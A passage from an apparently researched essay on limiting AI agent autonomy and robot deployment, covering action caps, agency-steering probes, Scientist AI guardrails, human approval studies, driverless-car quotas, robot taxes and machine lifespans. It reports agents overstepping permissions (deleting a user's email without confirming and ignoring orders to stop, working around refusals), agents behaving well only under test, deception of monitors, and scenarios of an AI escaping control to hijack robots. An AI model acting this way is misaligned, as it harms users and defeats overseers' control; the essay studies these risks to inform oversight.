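- Researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference compute than with training compute, and the relationship varies with the method, the task and the model.
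- Many people can run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing about each other, and each run is another chance for it to find a dangerous shortcut.
- Agents can store results and reuse them later, so it is unclear where one run ends and another begins.
- An agent that keeps learning can train itself to do in one step what used to take a long search. Its later answers would need little computation but be just as sophisticated.

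These are good reasons to doubt a cap on inference compute, but parallel running is also a problem for Osogami's own rule, because a thousand copies could each stay under the limit. The proposal therefore counts the joint actions of agents that work together, but Osogami admits that it offers no solution for agents that combine by chance.

The evidence would also be hard to collect. An agent with 20 permitted actions has about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten, so developers could test only a tiny sample. If n random trials produce no disaster, developers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the risk is under one in a million would therefore take about three million trials without a disaster, under conditions that matched real use. Osogami notes that an agent might recognise a test and behave well only until it was over.

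Raising a limit from 10 actions to 1,000 one action at a time would take 990 approvals. Increases of 10% would reduce that to about 49, but safety at the old limit would then be weaker evidence of safety at the new one. Osogami wants autonomy to grow slowly, so some of the delay is intended.

The most serious practical difficulty is deciding what counts as one action, since a single command can run a script that does a thousand things. Osogami answers that an agent isn't ready for release if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to vouch for each one. This position is consistent, but applied strictly it would rule out most coding agents.

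### Turning agency down inside the model

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would look inside the model instead of counting its actions. The two researchers, at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, want to measure three properties that recur in writing about agency:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences from task to task, whatever the task requires.
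- Independent operation is how far it proceeds on its own assumptions instead of asking.
- Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal by other means after a setback.

While a language model works, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple formula that estimates a property from those numbers. Researchers would run the model through scenarios that call for more or less independence, for example, and train a probe to tell them apart. Others have already used probes to read and change a chatbot's assumptions about its user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph want to do the same for agency, with a "slider" for each property:

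New activity = old activity + α × v

Here, v is the direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the property, and α is the strength of the push. Each slider runs from −1 to 1. If a regulator capped independent operation at 0.2 and the probe read 0.6, a controller would adjust α until the reading fell to 0.2.

Regulators could then set lower limits for sensitive industries and require tests before release. Insurers could charge more for agents with high readings. A hard ceiling would address risks to society as a whole, and nobody could develop or deploy a system above it. Boddy and Joseph compare this to emission standards but don't suggest a number.

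One advantage of the method is that a deceptive agent would probably find it harder to disguise its internal activity than its answers. Another is that the three sliders allow useful combinations, such as an agent for critical infrastructure that rarely acts independently but persists with its job.

However, Boddy and Joseph present only a design, which they say still needs empirical validation. A probe might detect something that merely accompanies independence in the training scenarios, in which case the slider would change the reading but not the behaviour. Models would also be difficult to compare, because the proposed unit is one standard deviation of the probe's readings on a set of test tasks, and a cautious model's readings may vary much less than a bold one's. Outside software could restore what the slider removed. For example, a short program that restarts the model after every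 failure would make the whole system persistent, however low the model's own reading was. Anyone who downloaded an open-weight model could also delete the controller.

### Systems that only predict

A more radical approach is to build systems that don't pursue goals. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, leads work on one such design, called "Scientist AI". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system can escape human control only if it has intelligence, the means to act, and goals, meaning preferences for some outcomes over others. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to estimate probabilities.

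It would have two parts. A world model would propose theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine would use the theories to estimate how likely a given statement is to be true. Each theory would count in proportion to its weight:

Weight ∝ prior probability of the theory × probability of the data if the theory is true

Simpler theories start with a higher prior probability. The system would average over all plausible theories instead of choosing one, which matters when it acts as a guardrail for another AI. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. One theory, with a weight of 0.6, puts the chance of a serious failure at 1%, and another, with a weight of 0.4, puts it at 30%. The average is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.126, or about 13%. A guardrail with a 5% threshold would therefore block the patch, but it would allow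 the patch if it used only the more probable theory.

Today's models learn to imitate text by people, who have goals, and then receive rewards for answers that people like. Scientist AI would instead treat text as evidence, taking it as fact that somebody wrote a sentence but allowing that the sentence may be false. Its training would also never reward a prediction for its effects on the world, so training would not encourage the system to learn to steer events.

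Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop this idea into a theorem. In simplified form:

Chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ R × C

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is tiny because a predictor could cause a difficult, planned disaster only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and random errors are rarely coordinated. C should be small because nothing in the training favours such predictors.

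This is plausible for elaborate deception, but the theorem assumes a bound on C, and the paper gives no measured value of either number for a real system. It also describes what the software that separates facts from claims must do, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or hostile prompts.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in a 2025 paper that users could also build agents around the predictor, as they can with other models that only answer questions. They propose having a second Scientist AI withhold dangerous answers, backed by laws and treaties. This would protect people only while every copy of the predictor ran behind such a filter. Someone who stole the predictor could run it without the filter and turn it into an agent.

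The guardrail would also have to be at least as capable as the agent it supervised. Bengio and colleagues therefore need very capable systems, which a strict capability ceiling might forbid. In the short term they plan to adapt an existing leading model as a guardrail, but they expect this to give much weaker safety assurances than a system trained from scratch.

### Does capability bring autonomy with it?

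Usage data suggest that people, as well as models, determine how much autonomy agents have. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions, many of them with its coding agent, Claude Code. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The growth was smooth rather than jumping with each model release, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Anthropic attributes it partly to users who came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious work. The median stretch was only about 45 seconds. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them.

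But people supervised hard tasks less than easy ones. They were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so models that can do longer jobs will tend to get more autonomy even if no developer chooses this. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The figures come from one company and predate today's models, and Claude did much of the classifying. They still suggest that developers can limit a model's autonomy without limiting its capability, but that users will keep giving more capable models more autonomy.

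Agents also exceed the limits that people try to set. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports cases at Anthropic where agents took a vague request as permission for much more than the user meant, sometimes with destructive results. Anthropic attributes this to excessive eagerness to finish the task, not to a hostile goal. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting her email without confirming and did not stop when she told it to. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent continued by another approach.

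Instructing a model to ask first is therefore a weak limit. The software around the model has to withhold the tool until somebody approves its use, and that protects people only if the approver actually considers the request.

### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of the requests they see, and it warns of "approval fatigue". Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

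Yan tested this more directly. In the experiment, 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

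People who judged every action let through about 40% of the seven excessive ones. The AI reviewer let through about 46%, and the standing rules let through the most, 60%. The rules failed mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the excessive actions when the agent asked. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 did so automatically. The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11 per person, but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

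No real money or data was at stake, which may have made people careless. But they had at most 18 requests to judge, and more than a third of the actions were excessive. Someone who sees hundreds of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, would probably do worse.

Many people stop checking an agent's requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, and even a careful reader can't judge a short command that runs a long hidden script.

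Actions that are harmless separately can sometimes be dangerous together, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. Reading a customer list and sending an email may each be fine, but together they can leak the list. A person who sees one request at a time will notice the danger only if they remember the earlier requests.

Anthropic offers a more hopeful interpretation. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newcomers, but they also interrupt it more often, in 9% of turns instead of 5%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are monitoring the work instead of approving each step. That may be true, but users most often interrupted to supply technical details or corrections, or because the agent was slow or doing too much. They were clearly watching whether the job got done,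 but it is less clear that they would notice an agent quietly exceeding its permission.

### Does competition reward removing the person?

Suppose an agent needs 100 actions and 10 minutes to do a job, and a person takes 15 seconds to approve each action. The approvals add 25 minutes, so the supervised job takes 35 minutes, three and a half times as long as the unsupervised one. If a better model does the same work in two minutes, the supervised job takes 27 minutes, more than 13 times as long. Because the approvals still take 25 minutes, supervision slows the job by a larger factor as the agent gets faster.

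Companies are responding as one would expect from this arithmetic. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has also moved many approvals from people to an automatic reviewer, and now interrupts users in only about 7% of chats that use the reviewer. *Let the Agent Do It?* gives both delivery pressure and fatigue as reasons practitioners keep approving requests.

A legal limit could remove the competitive advantage by applying to every company, but a carelessly written one would achieve little. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money alone and one that needs a single click to do so pose similar risks, so a company could comply by hiring someone to click without making its agent much safer. Regulators could instead test the approvers by mixing requests that should be refused in with the real ones and requiring a company's staff to catch a minimum share. Airports test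 baggage screeners similarly, with images of fake weapons.

Asking people less often would also help. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, about one in the 100-action job. A careful review of that one action would take two minutes instead of 25 minutes of clicking, and the reviewer would be more likely to read it. This wouldn't stop an agent from doing harm through a long series of individually reversible steps, a danger that Osogami's cap on consecutive actions addresses.

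## Could governments cap the number of robots?

Human approval limits what each machine does. A cap on numbers would limit how much all the machines could do together, even if nobody was watching any of them closely. How tight a cap is depends on how long the machines last, because once production has been steady for long enough:

Fleet = robots added each year × years each one stays in service

A country that adds 100,000 robots a year ends up with 400,000 in service if each lasts four years, and a million if each lasts ten. The two fleets are the same size for the first four years, so a government that capped production could see the numbers it expected and discover only later that it had allowed far more robots than it intended. Requiring every robot to be retired after four years would shrink the larger fleet from a million to 400,000, the same reduction as a 60% cut in production.

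### What a cap could count

A cap on output limits how many robots a country's factories make in a year, but not necessarily how many the country adds to its own fleet. Suppose the factories make 100,000 robots a year and export 40,000, while companies import 20,000. The home fleet gains 80,000 a year. If the government caps output at 60,000, a 40% cut, and the factories stop exporting, the home fleet still gains 80,000 a year.

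A cap on registrations avoids this problem, because it counts robots as they enter service, wherever they come from. A cap on the fleet counts the robots in service at one time, so an owner with a full allowance has to retire one robot before adding another. Only this cap directly limits the size of the fleet, but it requires a register that records when robots leave service as well as when they enter it.

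| Cap | What it counts | How the robots could still do more |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Robots made in the country each year | Companies import robots, or keep old ones longer |
| Registrations | Robots entering service each year | Owners keep old robots longer |
| Fleet | Robots in service at one time | Owners buy more capable robots, or run them for more hours |

Owners would respond to each cap differently. If new robots are scarce, owners will repair old ones, which keeps machines with outdated safety features in use. If places in the fleet are scarce, owners will fill each place with the most capable robot they can buy and run it day and night. After Japan agreed in 1981 to limit its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year, Japanese car makers similarly shifted towards larger and more expensive models. A cap on numbers could therefore speed up the spread of highly capable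 robots, which is a serious drawback if capability is what makes them dangerous.

Cars are easy to count because they already have identification numbers and licence plates. This is probably one reason the clearest existing caps all apply to driverless vehicles.

### The American limit

Federal safety standards in the United States were written for cars with human drivers, so a car without a brake pedal, for example, violates the standard for brakes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, can temporarily exempt a manufacturer from some standards, but the manufacturer may then deploy at most 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. These exemptions are mainly for testing new technology, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Congress designed them for conventional vehicles,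 long before companies wanted to sell rides in cars without steering wheels.

In July 2026, Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car company, received the first exemption from US vehicle safety standards for a passenger car with no manual controls. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers parts of eight standards, including those for brakes, mirrors and windscreen wipers (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA found that complying with them would stop Zoox from selling a car at least as safe overall as one that met them. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) says that Zoox's earlier permission let it demonstrate its cars but not charge for rides. The new exemption lets it deploy up to 5,000 cars over two years, though it still needs permits from individual states.

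The federal limit applies only to some driverless cars. Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* reports that Zoox needs approval because its cars lack steering wheels and pedals, and that Waymo's current fleet doesn't need it. Waymo, the market leader, can therefore add as many of its current cars as it likes without reaching the limit. This would be an odd place to draw the line if the aim were to limit the risk from driverless software, because robotaxi passengers don't steer even when the car has a steering wheel.

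The exemption should still produce useful safety information. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* (2026) lists its conditions. Zoox must send monthly reports on events such as lane departures and traffic citations, and report crashes, with video, within set periods. NHTSA wants this data to help it write a national standard for driverless vehicles. Trained staff must always be available to assist the cars remotely. The cars may not run in bad weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight, and NHTSA can order the whole fleet to stop if it finds an imminent danger.

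The conditions require these reports, and a regulator could impose the same conditions on a fleet of any size. The cap adds a limit on how much harm the cars can do while the regulator learns how safe they are. It must also be high enough for the cars to drive the miles needed to learn this. Suppose Zoox adds 2,500 cars at the start of each year and each drives 50,000 miles a year. The fleet would cover 125 million miles in the first year and 250 million in the second. Crashes on American roads kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death for the regulator to be 95% confident that its death rate is lower. Zoox could reach this total halfway through the second year.

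With a cap of 250 cars a year, collecting the same evidence would take nearly six years. By then the software would have changed so much that the early miles would provide little information about the current version. A very low cap can therefore delay a technology without anyone ever learning whether it is safe. The American cap seems large enough to avoid this if Zoox builds close to 2,500 cars a year.

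### Attempts to raise it

Congress has considered much higher limits. Automotive Fleet reported in 2017 that a Senate committee had approved a bill allowing each manufacturer 15,000 exempt vehicles in the first year and more after that. The bill never became law.

In February 2026, Representative Brett Guthrie introduced a bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Its original text would have raised the limit from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000 and let an exemption last up to five years. One exemption could then have covered 450,000 vehicles, 90 times as many as Zoox's. Any complete application would also have been approved automatically if the government did not decide on it within a year.

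The House Energy and Commerce Committee seems to have dropped the higher limit. The table of contents in its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), dated 19 May, no longer lists a section on general exemptions. ITS America's *Summary of Surface Transportation Reauthorization Legislation* (2026) covers the version the committee approved two days later and mentions no change to the cap. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) reports that this version contained no major provisions on driverless vehicles.

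The Trump administration still wants Congress to "lift restrictive deployment caps", as Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy put it in a letter to Congress on 22 July, quoted by Mondaq (2026). The obvious place to do so was the large highway bill due to pass by the end of September, but that bill had stalled by June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Highway Bill in Limbo Over EV Fees, Rail Safety, Senate Timing* (2026). Like the proposed ban on superintelligence, these bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

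NHTSA may make the cap irrelevant without Congress. It has proposed removing requirements that make no sense without a driver, such as a visible gear display and hand or foot controls for the brakes. Once cars like Zoox's comply with the rewritten standards, they will not need exemptions, and the limit of 2,500 will no longer apply to them. Hunton (2026), a law firm, concludes that an exemption can prove a concept but isn't suited to large-scale deployment, and NHTSA seems to agree.

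Some of the pending bills contain other kinds of cap. The SELF DRIVE Act would let the transportation secretary limit how many vehicles can be in paid testing in each place (FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026)). The highway bill would require the government to set a maximum number of driverless trucks for each remote assistant (CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*). If the maximum were ten, a company with 50 assistants on duty could run 500 trucks, and it could run more by hiring more assistants. This would keep human help in proportion to the fleet, and it would be fairly easy to check from staff records.

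A cap is also a clumsy way to address problems that have a known remedy. NHTSA warned developers on 8 July that driverless cars had repeatedly driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Halving the number of cars might halve the number of blocked ambulances, but a bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would address the problem more directly by requiring cars to leave an area within two minutes of an official notice.

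### Europe's quota and China's freeze

Since 2022 the European Union has allowed driverless vehicles for certain uses, provided that no more than 1,500 of any one type are registered across the Union each year. This quota is part of a "small series" scheme, which exempts low-volume vehicles from some of the usual approval rules.

In March 2026 the European Commission lifted the quota for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) replaces the quota with technical rules. A car may not exceed 30 km/h while parking itself, and it must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its direction of travel. Testers check that the car stops for the smallest object it should be able to detect, placed, for example, behind a curve or near the top of a ramp. According to Connected Automated Driving's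 *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the change should allow large-scale production.

The European quota therefore worked as a placeholder that gave officials about four years to write proper tests. It is less clear that it gave them any evidence, because the Commission justified the change by citing progress in the technology and new United Nations rules on steering and braking, not results from vehicles registered under the quota. Valet parking was also the easiest case, since the cars move slowly in a confined area. The Commission describes it as the start of lifting the limit, but robotaxis on public roads will need much harder tests.

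China stopped the growth of its robotaxi fleets for a few months. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stalled in Wuhan, stranding passengers and blocking traffic. Local police said the likely cause was a system fault. In April the authorities stopped issuing new permits, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities. Baidu's service in Wuhan also stopped, while its rivals Pony AI and WeRide said their existing services were running normally.

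Regulators told local governments to review safety and improve monitoring. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that the reviews finished in late June and that permits were gradually becoming available again by late July. Neither Baidu nor the government had publicly explained the outage. The regulators may have learned a lot from the review, but outsiders cannot tell whether the freeze led to a repair or only to a three-month delay. A published explanation would also have helped the other companies, which lost the same three months even though their cars had not stalled.

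An earlier Chinese freeze on robotaxi permits was clearly a delay. After Wuhan residents protested in 2024 that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs, regulators stopped approvals for several months to calm them. Permits resumed in early 2025. The pause may have given drivers a little time to adjust, but a few months is very short for someone who has to change occupation.

The Wuhan outage is an argument for some kind of cap. Human drivers usually make mistakes one at a time, but robots that share software can all fail at once, and the larger the fleet, the worse the failure. A single fault can stop all 1,000 robotaxis in a city if one company runs them, but only 500 if two companies with different software run half each. Limiting the share of a city's fleet that may depend on the same software would reduce this risk without reducing the total number of cars. Neither the American nor the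 European quota sets such a limit, so a manufacturer could put its whole annual allowance into one city.

### Robots in general

No one seems to have seriously proposed capping the number of humanoid robots, or of robots in general. The European Parliament wanted a register of robots in 2017, but the register would not have limited their number.

A cap might appeal to anyone who accepts the warning in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND. The paper warns about the combination of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and millions of mobile robots with capable hands. An enemy state, or an AI system that had escaped control, could take over many robots by exploiting a flaw they share. By then, a country's robots would far outnumber the officials responsible for protecting people from them. In one scenario, hijacked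 drones and vehicles carry explosives to the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other driverless vehicles block the roads needed by emergency services.

Both the number of robots and what each one can do matter in this scenario. Vermeer and colleagues note that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. A simple cap would count each as one robot, so a country could comply by replacing a million vacuum cleaners with a million humanoids, which would make the danger much worse. Regulators could give each type a different weight, but they would have to decide how many vacuum cleaners equal one humanoid, and manufacturers would argue over the weights.

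Vermeer and colleagues would restrict particular abilities in particular places instead. They consider broad bans neither desirable nor feasible in most cases, and their reasons apply equally well to a cap:

- Governments, companies and the public would have to agree that the restriction was worth its cost, and the abilities that make a robot dangerous are usually the ones that make it useful.
- Malicious manufacturers could ignore the rule, and with so many robots in use, inspectors would struggle to find the illegal ones.
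- Legitimate manufacturers could design products that met the exact wording of the rule but defeated its purpose.

Their alternative starts from the computer security principle that a system should have only the functions it needs. A robot that doesn't have to pick things up shouldn't have hands, and one that doesn't need a powerful onboard computer shouldn't have room for an AGI model. Regulators would ask manufacturers to justify each extra ability. Robots could also have limited speed and grip strength, and could accept software updates only while wired to an authorised charging station.

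The rule on wired updates would make it much harder to hijack a million robots in one night. The rule might also slow an urgent repair, since a robot with a known flaw would keep that flaw until it next returned to its charger. The rule still looks worthwhile, because most robots have to recharge often anyway.

These measures reduce the harm that each robot could do, so a government could tolerate more of them. But they work only if the locks hold, and Vermeer and colleagues themselves expect AGI to find new ways of hacking. A cap would limit the damage even if every other defence failed. It would be easier to set if anyone knew roughly how many hijacked robots a country could cope with, but Vermeer and colleagues don't estimate this number.

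One of their minor suggestions, that robots broadcast their location and status to nearby people and authorised systems, would make a cap easier to enforce. The broadcast is mainly meant to let people confirm that an approaching robot is harmless. An inspector could also use it to count the robots in a warehouse without going inside, although a dishonest owner could switch the signal off.

### A quota or a tax?

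A government could tax each robot instead of capping the number, and let companies decide how many are worth the money. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) gives the standard economic method for choosing between a tax and a cap. If a regulator knew exactly how valuable robots were to their owners, the choice would not matter. A cap of 100,000 robots would have the same effect as a tax at which companies chose to run 100,000.

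In practice the regulator has to guess. If robots turn out to be more useful than expected, a quota keeps the number fixed and companies go without robots that would have been worth having. Under a tax, companies pay up and the fleet grows, perhaps by too much. For straight-line relationships, the expected advantage of the tax is:

Advantage of a tax over a quota = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

Here, c is how steeply the value of one more robot falls as the fleet grows, b is how steeply the harm from one more robot rises, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the value. The tax is better if c is larger than b, and the quota is better if c is smaller.

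Suppose that in a fleet of 100,000 robots, the last one added earns its owner $10,000 a year and does $10,000 of harm a year to other people. The best number of robots is then 100,000, and the government can reach it with either a quota or a tax of $10,000 a year on each robot. Suppose also that every 1,000 robots added reduce the yearly earnings of the next one by $100. If every robot turns out to earn $5,000 a year more than expected, the quota keeps the fleet at 100,000, while under the tax companies add robots until the last one again earns $10,000, which happens at 150,000. The new best number depends on how quickly the harm from each additional robot rises as the fleet grows.

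| Rise in harm from the next robot, per 1,000 added | Best fleet after the surprise | Fleet under the quota | Fleet under the tax | Yearly loss from the quota | Yearly loss from the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 140,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 | $100 million | $6 million |
| $400 | 110,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 | $25 million | $400 million |

The loss is the value society misses out on by having too few or too many robots. It is about 16 times as large under the quota as under the tax when harm rises slowly, and 16 times as large under the tax as under the quota when harm rises quickly.

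Job losses are probably closer to the first row, since the second hundred thousand robots may displace about as many workers as the first, and this favours a tax. Hijacking could be more like the second row. Police and soldiers might be able to stop a few thousand hostile robots but not a few hundred thousand, so the harm would rise steeply somewhere in between, which favours a quota. Governments therefore need different instruments, as well as different limits, to address job losses and loss of control.

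An annual tax of $10,000 on each of 100,000 robots would raise $1 billion a year. If the government instead gave away quota permits, the companies that received them would keep the permits' value and have a reason to lobby against letting in competitors. The government could avoid this by auctioning the permits. It could also sell extra permits at a high fixed price, so that the number of robots could still grow if one kind proved unexpectedly useful.

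### How high would a robot tax be?

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked for a register of robots but rejected a proposal to tax robot owners and use the money to support or retrain workers who lost their jobs. The robotics industry had argued that such a tax would hold back innovation, and it welcomed the rejection.

The idea still has supporters. In *Navigating the future of work*, Ahn (2024) proposes taxing companies that use AI and robots that can make their own decisions. The money would support displaced workers, and the tax would discourage companies from automating jobs that people could do almost as cheaply. Ahn also suggests giving robots a legal personality similar to a company's, to clarify what the government is taxing. This seems unnecessary because, as Ahn concedes, governments already tax equipment that has no legal personality. A register of robots and their owners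 would be enough to send out the bills.

Most economists start from the view that a government should normally let companies produce things in the cheapest way and then redistribute the gains through taxes on income and spending. A 1971 result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees implies this. In their framework, a robot tax makes sense only if those taxes can't direct help to the people who lose from automation. An income tax, for example, treats a welder and a nurse with the same pay identically, even if robots threaten only the welder's job.

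Several economists have calculated what tax this would justify, and it is usually small. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), put the best US tax at 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles find that a government should tax robots only until today's routine workers, who are too far into their careers to retrain, have retired. Uwe Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023) finds that the best US tax is positive but brings only small gains, and that the tax becomes negligible as robots get cheaper.

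Taxes at these rates would hardly affect the number of robots. On a $50,000 robot that lasts four years, a 3.7% tax comes to $1,850, or about $460 a year, compared with the $10,000 a year in the example above. If manufacturers cut prices by 10% a year, the cuts would offset the tax in about four months.

Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo make a stronger case for changing the tax system in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020). They estimate that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%, but equipment and software at only about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. A company could therefore save money by replacing a worker with a machine that was no better at the job. They calculate that the best mix of taxes on labour and capital would raise employment by about 4%. A government could remove much of this bias by taxing labour less, without having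 to define a robot.

All these models cover wages, employment and inequality, but not the possibility that somebody hijacks the robots or that people lose control of them. They are good evidence against a high tax to protect jobs, but they can't be used to work out how high a tax for safety should be. Such a tax would have to reflect the expected harm from each additional robot, and nobody has a credible estimate of that.

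### Getting round a limit

Some companies could respond to a cap or a tax by moving abroad. A factory can move its robots to another country and ship the products back, but robotaxis and robots that look after elderly people at home have to be where their customers are. Limits on robots that serve local customers would therefore be much harder to avoid than limits on robots that make goods for export. Ahn wants international agreements to stop companies moving to countries without a robot tax, but these would require the same kind of cooperation that has been so hard to get for AI models.

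Moving production abroad could also make the security problem worse. Many of the leading makers of humanoid robots are Chinese, and Vermeer and colleagues warn that depending on Chinese suppliers would expose the United States to spying and sabotage. An American cap on output that didn't cover imports would increase that dependence. A cap on registrations would not favour foreign factories, and it could exclude suppliers the government did not trust.

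Manufacturers would find it cheaper to change how their machines are classified than to move. Zoox could avoid the American cap by fitting an unused steering wheel and pedals, along with the other equipment that the standards require. The European quota applies to each vehicle type, so a manufacturer with three approved types can register 4,500 vehicles a year instead of 1,500. A limit on each company would encourage companies to set up subsidiaries. A general cap on robots would be even easier to avoid, because there is no natural unit to count. A manufacturer could mount eight arms on one base and call it one robot, or replace a machine's onboard computer with control from a data centre and call the machine a tool.

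A tax based on a robot's price would handle the eight-armed machine fairly well, since that machine would presumably cost about as much as the robots it replaced. But the tax would give companies a reason to sell the body cheaply and charge for the software separately. It would also fall as robots got cheaper, even if they were no less dangerous. A fixed tax per robot, set by the kind of work it does, might be harder to avoid, much as road tax differs for cars and lorries, though officials would have to keep the categories up to date.

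Robots that build robots would be the hardest to control. A company that made robots for its own use wouldn't sell them, so a cap on sales would miss them, and a cap on registrations would cover them only if the company reported them honestly. Production could also grow very fast. If each robot built one more every year, 1,000 robots would become more than a million in ten years. Suppose a cap held the number of legal robots constant and somebody hid 1% as many. If the hidden robots doubled every year, they would outnumber the legal ones in less than seven years.

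Robots can't yet do this without people, because they depend on mines, chip factories and suppliers of precision parts that employ many human workers. While that remains true, a government could count the parts instead of the finished robots. A humanoid needs dozens of motors and gearboxes as well as a computer, so a factory that bought 400,000 joint motors but registered only 1,000 robots would have to account for the extra motors. But motors are much easier to make than advanced AI chips, so this check would be weaker than the chip controls that Scher and colleagues propose. It would also stop working once robots could make the motors themselves.

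## How would a limited lifespan work?

Replacing robots sooner keeps a fleet smaller, but the main safety reason to limit a machine's lifespan is that the machine then stops by default, even if nobody notices that something has gone wrong. An ordinary off switch works only if somebody uses it. The lifespan limit could be a date fixed at the factory, like the four-year lifespan of the replicants in *Blade Runner*, or a short period that an owner or regulator can renew.

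### What can expire

A warehouse robot has a body, software that controls it, and a stored memory of what it has done. It also has permission to do things such as open doors or order spare parts. Any of these could expire while the others continued.

| What expires | How it ends | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Parts wear out, or a counter locks the motors | Software and memory, which the owner can load into a new body |
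| Software | The program refuses to run after a set date | Copies without the date check, and memory that a successor can read |
| Stored memory | The system deletes its records | Notes saved elsewhere, and anything that training has built into the model |
| Permission to act | Other computers, locks or chips stop accepting its credentials | Any ability that needs no permission |

O'Reilly's *Simply a Matter of Time*, a chapter from a book about androids, contrasts the replicants with the Cylons of *Battlestar Galactica*, who are initially immortal because a humanoid Cylon's memories pass to a new body when the old one dies. Real robots are closer to the Cylons, since an owner can copy a four-year-old robot's software and memory into a new body. If the old robot had learned to do something dangerous, the new one will do it too. Limiting how long each body runs removes worn parts and reduces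 the number of robots, but it does little about what they have learned.

Ending the software has a similar weakness. If a company retires a model after a year but gives its successor the same files, including a half-finished plan, the successor may carry on with the plan. Deleting the memory every night would make long plans harder, but an agent could still leave itself instructions in a shared document. Customers would also lose an assistant that remembered their work. To stop one generation from passing plans to the next, a developer would have to end both the software and the memory, and check what the new system could read.

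An expired permission is harder to get around by copying, because the copy has expired too. The check can also run on someone else's equipment, so a bank's computer can refuse an agent's payment whether the request comes from the original program or a copy. But a robot can push a person over without approval from another system, so a limit on dangerous movement would have to control the robot's motors or battery.

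Separate limits also make sense because hardware and software age at different speeds. Morabito and Tatipamula (2026) point out in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* that AI models and the tools around them change within days or weeks, while robots, vehicles and medical devices may stay in service for decades. A single expiry date would either force owners to scrap working hardware or let outdated software keep running. A regulator can avoid this by issuing a renewable permission and renewing it only for robots whose software is up to date.

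### Death by default

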